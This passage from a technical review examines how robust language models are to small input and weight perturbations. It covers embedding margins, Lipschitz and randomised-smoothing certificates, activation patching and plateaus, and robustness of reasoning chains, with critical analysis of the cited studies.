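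If the margin is 0.5 and the nearest token is 1.5 away, we can't tell from the margin whether switching to that token would change the prediction. In the example with a gradient of length 4, a replacement in a typical random direction would change the logit margin by only about 1.5 × 0.0625 = 0.09, far less than the 2 needed for a flip. But real tokens don't lie in random directions, and a replacement that changes the meaning may have a much larger effect, so the only way to know is to run the model with the new token.

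Fort found that freely changing one embedding in Pythia-70M could determine about 24 output tokens. Replacing whole tokens, chosen one at a time from the full vocabulary, took about 12 replacements to force one chosen output token and 33 to force four. A better search might need fewer replacements, but the difference is so large that a tiny embedding margin is weak evidence that changing a few words would alter the prediction.

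The distances between tokens are also very uneven. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested whether the embeddings lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, within the larger space. On such a surface, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow roughly as rᵏ, where k is the surface's dimension, so a plot of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r should be a straight line with slope k. A significant change of slope at short distances shows that the neighbourhood is either irregular or very sharply curved.

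| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens that failed the manifold test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so a few clear failures are enough to reject the hypothesis for the whole vocabulary. A token that passes may still be in a region with an irregularity that the test missed. Robinson and colleagues also had to estimate the range of distances over which the test is valid.

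These findings make it hard to interpret one fixed radius for all tokens. Near "#" in GPT-2, the estimated dimension is about 53, so increasing the radius by 10% would multiply the number of tokens inside it by 1.1⁵³, or about 156. Other tokens may have almost no close neighbours. The same embedding margin could therefore cover hundreds of possible replacements for one token and none for another.

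Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. They support this with a theorem about typical transformers, but they didn't measure any responses, so the prediction remains a hypothesis. The irregularity is in where the tokens lie, and the model still computes a continuous function of its embeddings, so gradients and adversarial margins still meaningfully describe that function. But the finding undermines the assumption that a short move through embedding space corresponds to a small change in meaning.

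For a model that accepts only text, it makes sense to report the embedding margin together with the distance to the nearest tokens and the results of actual token replacements. Trying every replacement at one position in GPT-2 takes 50,256 runs, and doing this at every position in a 20-token prompt takes about a million. The gradient can shorten the list of replacements to try, as in HotFlip.

Some systems do accept continuous inputs. Fort points to models that insert vectors computed from images between the text embeddings, and to retrieval systems that add documents as vectors instead of words. A small change to an image can move its vectors slightly in many directions, so for these inputs the embedding margin describes changes that could occur.

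## Guaranteed bounds on how far an input can move

A search for flips gives only an upper limit on the adversarial margin. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a certain radius can flip the prediction, so the adversarial margin is at least that radius. If a search finds a flip at a distance of 0.5 and a certificate covers a radius of 0.2, the margin is between 0.2 and 0.5. A small certified radius can mean the prediction is fragile, or only that the proof is weak.

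### Limiting how fast the margin can change

The most direct certificate uses a limit on the model's slope. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. If the logit margin m has the constant L, then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than m(x) / L, so the predicted token cannot change within that radius. With a margin m(x) of 2 and a constant L of 10, the certified radius is 0.2.

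The certified radius resembles the first-order estimate m / ‖g‖ but can't exceed it, because L bounds the slope everywhere and so is never smaller than ‖g‖, the slope at one point. A constant that holds only within some distance of the input also works, provided that the certified radius is no larger than that distance.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so the usual approach is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. For a matrix, the constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is a valid upper bound but often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. After 24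 layers alternating in this way, the product is about 17 million, while the true constant is still 1.

Interval bounds track the range of values that each number in the network can take, without using slopes. If each entry of the hidden state (1, 0.6) can move by up to 0.1, the logit for "Paris" stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and the one for "France" between 1.0 and 1.4. These ranges don't overlap, so "Paris" keeps the higher logit. Over many layers the ranges become too wide, because the method doesn't account for two numbers depending on the same input. If a and b can each move by up to 0.1, the method computes that a + b and a − b can each move by up to 0.2. It then computes that their sum can move by up to 0.4, although that sum is 2a and can move by only 0.2.

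### Why attention has no global constant

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives no finite bound for a standard transformer. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

A case with one-number embeddings shows why. Let a head attend to three tokens with the values 0, s and −s. At the token with value 0, all attention scores are zero, so the head gives each token a third of its attention and outputs their mean. Raising that token's value slightly moves attention towards s and away from −s. Leaving out weights that only rescale the output, the output changes at the rate

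a · Var + 1/3 = 2as²/3 + 1/3

where Var is the variance of the three values and a is the product of the query and key weights. With a = 1, the rate is 1 when s is 1, about 67 when s is 10 and about 6,667 when s is 100. No single constant covers every s.

The proof needs inputs of unlimited size, which a real model never receives. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, add that normalisation layers rescale the vectors before they reach attention, so their maximum size depends only on the model's weights. They prove that when the vectors are bounded, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer grows at most in proportion to √n for a text of n tokens. They also prove a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows faster than exponentially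 with the size of the vectors.

On real text, Castin and colleagues measured slower growth in BERT and GPT-2, roughly proportional to the fourth root of n. At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would raise the constant about threefold instead of tenfold. But they measured the slope at particular inputs, and a certificate has to cover every point around them. They also constructed inputs to the attention layers for which the constant grew like √n, so the theoretical limit can't be improved much for ordinary text lengths.

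Normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded, but it can also turn a small change into a large one. Moving a vector of length 0.01 by 0.02 can reverse its direction, which becomes a very large change once the vector is rescaled to a standard length. A useful bound for the whole model therefore also requires a proof that no vector comes close to zero before normalisation.

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores tokens by the distance between their vectors instead of the dot product. If queries and keys share the same weights, L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed text length. This is useful for designing a new model, but it can't be used to certify an existing model that uses dot-product attention.

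### What a small constant costs in accuracy

One can also train a transformer so that its Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed the normalisation layers, changed the scaling of attention, and limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector after every training step. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

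| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Strictest limit on weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate. Dividing a margin of 2 by that bound gives a guaranteed input distance far below the smallest positive number that FP32 can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

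The bound becomes very large because the layers' constants multiply. Newhouse and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each block's output a weighted average, with weight 1/N on the new computation and the rest on the block's input, where N is the number of layers. If the new computation in each of 12 blocks has a constant of 1, the whole stack also has a constant of 1. If the new computation has a constant of 25, each block's average has a constant of up to 3, and the stack has a constant of up to 3¹² ≈ 530,000.

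Even the bound of 10 guarantees less than it seems to, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square. A small root mean square across 50,000 logits still allows a large change in two of them. In the worst case, the whole change raises one logit and lowers another, and the margin can shrink by about 3,160 times the size of the input change. A margin of 2 would be safe only against changes of about 0.0006 per embedding entry, in a model whose embeddings have a root mean square of at most 1. A bound derived for the margin itself might be much tighter.

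The true constants may also be far smaller than the bounds. The largest internal value Newhouse and colleagues saw in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. This suggests that the model operates far from the worst case, but it doesn't measure the model's sensitivity. They did test robustness directly on small image classifiers. Two networks with about 45% accuracy had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

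Certification by Lipschitz bounds has advanced further for image models than for language models. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes certified image models with a billion parameters, and their results were still improving with size. The paper notes, however, that there is no straightforward way to control the Lipschitz constant of attention.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no limit on the model's slope. Instead of certifying the model itself, it certifies a vote among many noisy runs:

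1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input embeddings.
2. Run the model and record the top token.
3. Repeat many times and output the token that wins most often.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy run produces the winning token, and pB the probability of the strongest alternative. No change to the embeddings can alter the winner within the radius

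R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because moving the input only moves the centre of the noise. The old and new clouds of noisy inputs largely overlap, so the votes can't change much. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give the exact limit for noise in a model's weights, and the same inequality holds for noise in its input. If an outcome has probability p, then after a move of length r its probability is at least

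Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The lower limit on the winning token's probability falls as r grows. Applying the inequality to "any token but the alternative" gives an upper limit on the alternative's probability, and this limit rises at the same rate. The two limits meet at r = R. In the example, both reach 0.5 at a distance of 0.64.

Testing with random noise can therefore support a guarantee against worst-case changes, but only for the vote. In the earlier linear example with 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 32 flipped about 16% of runs. That length corresponds to σ = 0.5, and putting 0.84 and 0.16 into the formula gives a radius of 0.5, which equals the distance to the nearest flip. The radius is only a sixty-fourth of the noise length, so a prediction must remain stable under very strong noise to have even a modest guaranteed radius.

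We also have to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. If 1,000 runs at σ = 0.125 all agree, we can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.997. The certified radius is then 0.34, although the true distance is 0.5. More runs would bring the radius closer to the true distance.

The certificate applies to the vote over noisy runs, not to the original model. Suppose the original model changes its answer in a tiny region 0.01 away from the prompt. Random noise almost never lands there, so the vote is unaffected and its certified radius of 0.64 can be correct, but a single run without noise still gives a different answer if the input moves into that region. To benefit from the guarantee, one has to use the vote in place of the model. At 1,000 runs per token, a 500-token answer would take 500,000 runs.

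### Certificates for changed words

A similar vote can protect against word substitutions. Keep s of a prompt's n words at random, mask the others, run the model, and repeat. If an attacker changes d words, the mask hides all of them in a fraction C(n − d, s) / C(n, s) of the runs, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The masked prompt is the same as before in those runs, so each answer's share of the vote can change by at most

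Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

The most likely token can lose at most Δ of probability and another token can gain at most Δ, so the most likely token stays the most likely if its lead exceeds 2Δ. The table gives the lead needed for this guarantee with a 20-word prompt.

| Words kept | One changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | impossible |
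| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Keeping fewer words gives stronger certificates, but the model then has very few words to predict from. Predicting from so few words is more realistic when judging whether a long review is positive than when completing "The Eiffel Tower is in".

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the votes more informative. It replaces words with synonyms instead of masking them, discards variants whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and counts the votes of the rest. Its condition for safety is a lead greater than 2γΔ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how stable the meaning is after the replacements.

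The synonyms weaken the argument behind the certificate because, unlike a mask, a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the method may insert a different synonym, so the two prompts can differ even when the changed word is among those replaced. A value of γ below 1 makes the certificate larger, so using one requires a proof that covers every substitution the attacker could make. Wang and colleagues also first have a language model shorten the text to its most important words. Their radius counts changes to the shortened text, but a change to the original could affect which words the model selects.

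Small sets of word substitutions, like small sets of deletions, can be checked exhaustively, which certifies the original model without a vote. If each of 20 words has 10 permitted synonyms, there are 200 single substitutions, 19,000 pairs and 1.14 million triples. The result is exact for a model of any size, apart from numerical noise, but it covers only the listed synonyms.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that allows a stated fraction of the perturbed prompts to fail. Its certificates therefore describe typical edits but don't rule out a damaging one. Even with this weaker guarantee, the unmodified models could be certified only on certain tasks and to a limited extent. At current model sizes, the available guarantees apply to a vote, apply to a short list of edits, or allow exceptions. Lipschitz bounds have not yet given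 a useful radius for an accurate transformer, even at 145 million parameters.

### Tolerance to changes in the weights

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured performance on general knowledge, maths, programming and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to some noise level and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. When they changed the weights in the worst direction they could find, scores collapsed at the smallest distance they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01.

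Chen and colleagues apply the smoothing inequality to a model's weights to prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can lower the model's average score when its weights are noisy. With a noise level of 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, the score stays above 0.5 as long as the change to all 7 billion weights has a combined length of less than 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, some 65,000 times as much. The theorem is sound, but it covers only extremely small updates.

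Tolerance to weight changes should imply tolerance to some token substitutions, because the embedding table is part of the weights. Replacing one token's embedding with another's has the same effect as rewriting the first token's row of the table. Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic and note that it considers only the first layer. It also assumes that the tokenisation stays roughly the same. They expect it to cover pairs with very similar embeddings, such as a word with and without a leading space, but only a small fraction of all substitutions.

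The argument also has a gap when a token occurs twice in a prompt, because rewriting its embedding row changes both occurrences, while an ordinary edit may change only one. In the main training experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 with noise added to its weights. This widened the basins and reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, but neither result measures the effect of changing the prompt rather than the weights.

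### A penalty for unstable attention

*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* builds a training penalty from the same variance that appears in Kim and colleagues' proof. It considers the difference between a token's embedding and the value that one attention layer predicts for it from earlier tokens. For one-number embeddings, the slope of this difference is

1 − a · Var

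where Var is now the variance of the earlier values, weighted by attention. When the slope reaches zero, the difference no longer determines the embedding locally, and the paper treats this as a boundary of instability. The penalty is −log|1 − a · Var|, which grows without limit near the boundary. With a = 0.2, it is 0.22 for a variance of 1 and 1.61 for a variance of 4. Support tokens are the positions closest to the boundary.

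The paper proves this formula and its version for longer embeddings. It doesn't prove that a model trained with the penalty has a larger adversarial margin. The distance to the boundary isn't a logit margin, and the penalty acts on an extra attention layer attached to the embeddings, not on the attention layers that make the prediction.

The evidence for robustness comes from experiments with models of 27.5 million parameters. The penalty hardly affected perplexity on clean Wikipedia text (15.57 with it, 15.53 without). Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the embeddings multiplied perplexity by about 776 without the penalty and 365 with it. On a collection of simple books, the factors were 413 without the penalty and 131 with it.

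The improvement is large, but both models predicted poorly at that noise level. On Wikipedia text, the factors correspond to perplexities of roughly 12,000 for the ordinary model and 5,700 for the penalised one. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would give a perplexity of 8,192, so the ordinary model did worse than guessing and the penalised one only somewhat better. The penalised model also did better at lower noise levels, but by a smaller margin.

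Longer embeddings could also explain part of the gain, because the noise had a fixed size. If the learned coupling a became negative, a larger variance would reduce the penalty, so training with the penalty could lengthen the embeddings.

The weakest nonzero penalty tested, 0.02, gave the smallest increase in perplexity on both datasets. Each strength had only one trained model, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs. The exact penalty would also take much more computation in larger models, since it requires the determinant of a matrix at every position. Going from the 384-number embeddings in these experiments to 4,096 would multiply the arithmetic for each determinant by about 1,200.

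## How a disturbance spreads through layers and generated text

A Lipschitz bound multiplies together the largest growth each layer allows, so it may far exceed how much the disturbance from an ordinary typo actually grows. We can measure that growth by running the model on the correct and misspelled prompts and comparing the hidden states after each layer. If the typo changes the next token, that token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the comparison has to continue through the generated text.

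### Comparing hidden states layer by layer

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tracked spelling errors through five open models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all positions in the prompt and calculated

divergence = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_noisy)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the divergence is 0.04. Averaging over positions allows a comparison even when a typo changes the number of tokens. But the next token depends directly only on the last position, and the average over a long prompt can hide a large change there.

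The errors included typos, scanning errors, altered spacing and capitals, and homophones, all in maths problems from GSM8K. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was high in the early layers, and between 20% and 60% of it disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, at most about 5% disappeared, except with homophones, where 35% to 40% did.

In these three models, the divergence tended to grow with depth. The growth was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models. Divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times at 7 billion and 4.1 times at 14 billion. The recovery figures don't show this growth. Their formula is

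recovery = (first divergence − last divergence) / first divergence

which gives −200% if the divergence triples. None of the published values is negative, so Labiosa and colleagues probably counted growth as zero recovery.

Divergence can fall even when the model hasn't repaired the error. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, which is called a residual connection. If a layer adds (10, 10) to both (3, 4) and (4, 3), the results are (13, 14) and (14, 13). The difference between the vectors is as large as before, but the divergence falls from 0.04 to 0.003 because the part they share has grown. This growth still protects the prediction, because normalisation later divides both vectors by their greater length, which shrinks the difference between them.

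Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Chaos in reason* by computing each component's derivatives separately. Attention and the feed-forward networks enlarge disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the growth. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections may also let a model work like a collection of shallower networks, so that no single path through the layers is essential. This remains a hypothesis, though it fits with observations that some components compensate when others fail.

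The amount of divergence is a poor guide to how many answers go wrong. In a test with three further kinds of typo, the final divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B (angles of about 21° to 27°) and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5-mini (about 10° to 12°). Yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean prompts, while Phi kept only 60% to 72%. Each model was tested on the problems it had answered correctly, so the two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large. Angles in the two models' hidden spaces also don't have a common scale.

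Within one model, divergence predicts errors slightly better. In the last few layers of Phi-3.5-mini, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher for problems that the errors spoiled than for those they didn't. If divergence is normally distributed in both groups, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen spoiled problem has higher divergence than a randomly chosen unspoiled one about 64% of the time. A small change in the output can also hide a large shift in the hidden states, as Chan and colleagues point out.

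### Restoring clean states

Divergence shows where the hidden states differ, but not whether the difference causes the error, which activation patching can test. Labiosa and colleagues took problems that a model solved with the clean prompt but not with the misspelled one. They ran the model on the misspelled prompts, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from the clean run, and counted how many of the problems it then solved.

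The patching experiment had two controls. Restoring every layer at once shows the most that patching can achieve, and inserting random vectors shows what happens without any clean information. A model's results counted as confirmed only if restoring every layer recovered at least 80% of the failed problems.

| Model | Recovered by restoring every layer | Correlation between divergence and single-layer recovery |
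|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

Only Phi and Llama passed. In both, restoring an early layer helped most (layers 1 to 8 in Phi and layer 1 in Llama). The correlations were strongly negative, so restoration generally helped less at layers where the hidden states differed more.

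Neighbouring layers give similar results, so each model's layers provide only about as much evidence for these correlations as three to five independent measurements would. Labiosa and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but a rank correlation across five independent points cannot reach that level, because a perfect match or perfect reversal of the ranking arises by chance 1 time in 60.

The method may also produce part of the pattern. A restored layer passes its clean state to every later layer, so an early patch repairs more of the network than a late one. After a late patch, the earlier layers still hold disturbed states for the prompt, and the model uses them whenever it generates another token. Recovery would therefore tend to fall with depth in any model, and it would correlate negatively with divergence wherever divergence rises with depth.

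That explanation fits Llama better than Phi. If Phi's divergence is highest in the early layers, where patching also works best, the correlation should be positive. The reported value of −0.88 makes sense only if the initial spike is very short and the divergence then rises slowly.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also passed the check, at 85%. Restoring one layer to its clean state recovered an average of 73% of failed problems when the layer was in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. Using random vectors instead recovered 20.5%, so some of this recovery did not depend on the clean states.

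A layer where restoration helps isn't necessarily a good place for a permanent repair. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on misspelled problems and attached them to a few consecutive layers at a time. Adapters in the middle layers lowered accuracy on misspelled problems, by as much as 7.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B. Adapters in the deepest layers changed accuracy by about 1 point or less in the three models with usable results. Unlike a patch, an adapter changes how the model processes every input, including clean ones, and a change in an early layer affects every layer after it.

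### Stable regions and activation plateaus

Patching can also insert states that lie between two real ones, which shows how a model responds as a disturbance grows. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took two prompts and saved the vector after the first layer at the last position of each. They then ran the first prompt with the vector

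A + α(B − A)

in place of its own vector A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

In one pair of prompts, Qwen2-0.5B continued "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet", and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very" with "a". As α rose, the final state hardly moved, then jumped, then hardly moved again, and the difference between the two tokens' logits did the same. The flat part around a real state is called an activation plateau, and the whole area in which the output stays nearly the same is called a stable region. For two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within one stable region.

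They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured how far an early-layer vector must move before the model's final state changes sharply. The vectors had a typical length of 56. The final state changed fastest after a move of about 21 towards another real vector, or about 26 towards a random vector with the same average statistics. Real vectors also had flatter plateaus around them than random or artificially constructed ones, which suggests that the stability is specific to states the model produces when it reads text.

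In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in comparisons of this kind. Moving from a vector x towards a target adds a multiple of (target − x), which also removes part of x, and this removal has a strong effect itself. When they instead moved along the difference between two unrelated vectors, real and random vectors gave nearly the same results. The KL divergence still plateaued, staying low at first and then rising roughly in a straight line.

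### Error correction that depends on direction

A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't represent them all at right angles to one another, so each active concept slightly disturbs the others. In theory, such a network should suppress these small disturbances while still responding to real changes in a concept. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this prediction.

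They rotated a hidden state a without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · u

where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. A rotation of 30° keeps 87% of the original vector and adds a new part half as long as the original. The amount removed is the same for every direction u, which avoids the unfair comparison that Lee and Heimersheim had identified.

Most of the experiments rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the shift at the second-to-last layer. The angle at which the median shift over 30 short texts passed a threshold marked the edge of the plateau. To find directions that represent concepts, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated towards mixtures of two such directions and fitted the exponent p in

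(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the plateau ends in each pure direction, φ sets the mixture (45° for equal parts), and α is the angle at which the plateau ends for that mixture. If p is 2 and the two pure directions have the same angle, every mixture has that angle too. If p is greater than 2, the plateau ends at a larger angle for the mixture, so the model is more sensitive to the pure concepts.

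The average exponent was 2.42 for the concept directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control. It was also above 2 for concept directions in five other models, at different layers and with other measures of the output, including KL divergence.

The effect is consistent but small. Suppose the plateau ends at 30° in both pure directions. With an exponent of 2.3, the median for concept directions, the plateau for an equal mixture would end at 31.5°, compared with 45° if the thresholds were completely independent. The true effect may be larger, since the directions found from sentence pairs only approximate those the model uses. In a small artificial network with known concepts, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from them.

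Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or a mechanism that pulls unusual states back towards familiar ones. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high exponent that didn't behave like concepts, so a high exponent alone isn't enough to identify a concept.

### What plateaus do to derivative-based estimates

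On a plateau, a local derivative can greatly overestimate the distance to a flip. Suppose that the logit margin after a move of length s is

m(s) = 2 − 4 / (1 + e^(5 − s))

At the start, the margin is 1.97 and its slope is −0.027. Dividing the margin by the size of the slope gives an estimated distance of 74 before the predicted token changes, but it changes at 5. At s = 4.5, close to the boundary, the estimated remaining distance is 0.52 and the true distance is 0.50.

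A Lipschitz bound errs in the opposite direction because it has to cover the steepest part of the curve. The steepest slope here is 1, so the certified radius is 1.97. As with saturation, second derivatives don't help, and evaluating the margin at several distances along the direction of interest is more reliable. The experiments on plateaus mostly disturbed hidden states after the first few layers, so it is less certain how flat the response is to changes in the input embeddings.

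Rounding also creates plateaus, at a far smaller scale. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps using 32-bit arithmetic. Most steps had no effect on the final hidden state, but a few made it jump. On one set of questions, the median slope was 0 and the mean was about 8.8 million.

A jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a slope of 10 million even though the state has barely moved, so the enormous mean doesn't indicate a fragile prediction. In the same experiment, the largest shift was about 0.015, and the average logit margin of 0.54 fell only to 0.50 at its lowest. Estimating a derivative from two runs therefore requires a step well above the rounding scale. With a perturbation of 0.1, the directions that grew most were those the Jacobian predicted, but at 10⁻¹⁰ nearly all directions grew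 similarly.

Rounding matters when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two logits were nearly equal, then recorded which token ranked first at each point on a grid of about 200 by 200 tiny perturbations. The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, whereas a single straight boundary would separate fewer than 1% of them. At this scale, there is no smooth boundary between the two tokens that a gradient could locate.

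### After the first flipped token

With greedy decoding, a perturbation can change the hidden states for many tokens without changing the text. Once it flips a token, the perturbed and unperturbed runs receive different inputs. Two long answers will probably diverge somewhere even if flips are rare, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests of numerical noise.

A flip in the predicted token may still have no lasting effect. A model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "France" instead of "Paris" can name the city a few words later, so a question about the city would get the same answer. A wrong digit in a calculation is harder to undo, because later steps copy it.

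We can separate a perturbation's direct effect from the effect of the changes it causes in the generated text. First, we feed the same continuation to the clean and perturbed runs and compare their predictions at each position. Any difference must come from the original perturbation. Then we let both runs generate freely and attribute any additional difference to the generated tokens that changed.

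Jaca and colleagues took the second approach. They added small random vectors of fixed length to a prompt's embeddings and followed the hidden state of each newly generated token. The runs moved apart in sudden jumps, and the distance between them stayed bounded. They interpret this as chaos, in which a small initial difference grows on average as

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ e^(λt)

with a positive λ. The jumps are what one would expect from flipped tokens, however, and smooth exponential growth is a less natural description of them. Bounded distance doesn't imply recovery either. Normalisation limits the length of the hidden states, so even two unrelated texts would stay within a bounded distance of each other.

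Labiosa and colleagues offer indirect evidence that damage accumulates over long answers. An adapter in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5-mini lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, but by only 1.8 on multiple-choice questions with short answers. The two tasks differ in more than answer length, so this comparison can't establish that length caused the larger drop.

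The study also shows that a limit on answer length can easily distort the results. One intervention seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points when answers were limited to 100 tokens, but the same trained weights lowered it by 3.5 points when the limit was 512. Unfinished answers had been scored as empty, which favoured anything that made the model write less.

### Do longer chains of reasoning absorb disturbances?

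Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this question in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, published at ICLR 2026. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each step takes the previous hidden state and the original input. A change in the hidden state grows by a factor of at most γ per step, and a change in the input adds at most C times its size. After K steps, the change in the output is at most

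(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖

where δ is the change in the input and A is the largest possible change after the first step, per unit of input change. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1 and conclude that the limit falls as the number of steps rises, without ever reaching zero.

The formula doesn't support the first part of this conclusion. The upper limit falls only if A is greater than C / (1 − γ), but A can't exceed C because the first step always starts from the same hidden state, zero. Since C is smaller than C / (1 − γ) when γ is between 0 and 1, the limit rises and levels off. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and close to 2 after many. The actual change can be smaller than the limit, so a limit above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains.

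The assumption that each step is smooth is also a problem, because real models pass discrete tokens from one step to the next. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the hidden state can change which one is chosen, and no finite γ can bound this jump.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Wang and colleagues asked four models the same questions in different wordings and measured how much the answers varied, using an entropy score that is zero when all the answers agree. Variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. When the models were instructed to use between 1 and 16 steps, variation fell at first and then levelled off.

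The averages combine models of very different ability, so some of the apparent benefit of more steps could reflect which models and questions produce long answers. On a set of maths problems, for example, variation was 0.475 for Llama-2-7B and 0.097 for Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model that reasons at length. The experiment with requested step counts partly addresses this, but the models didn't always follow the instruction, and the analysis used the number of steps they actually wrote. A comparison within each question and model would be more convincing.

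### Do a few tokens carry most decisions?

If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong and one error ruins the text, a text of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that most tokens matter little. They propose separate error rates for k key tokens and the remaining n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

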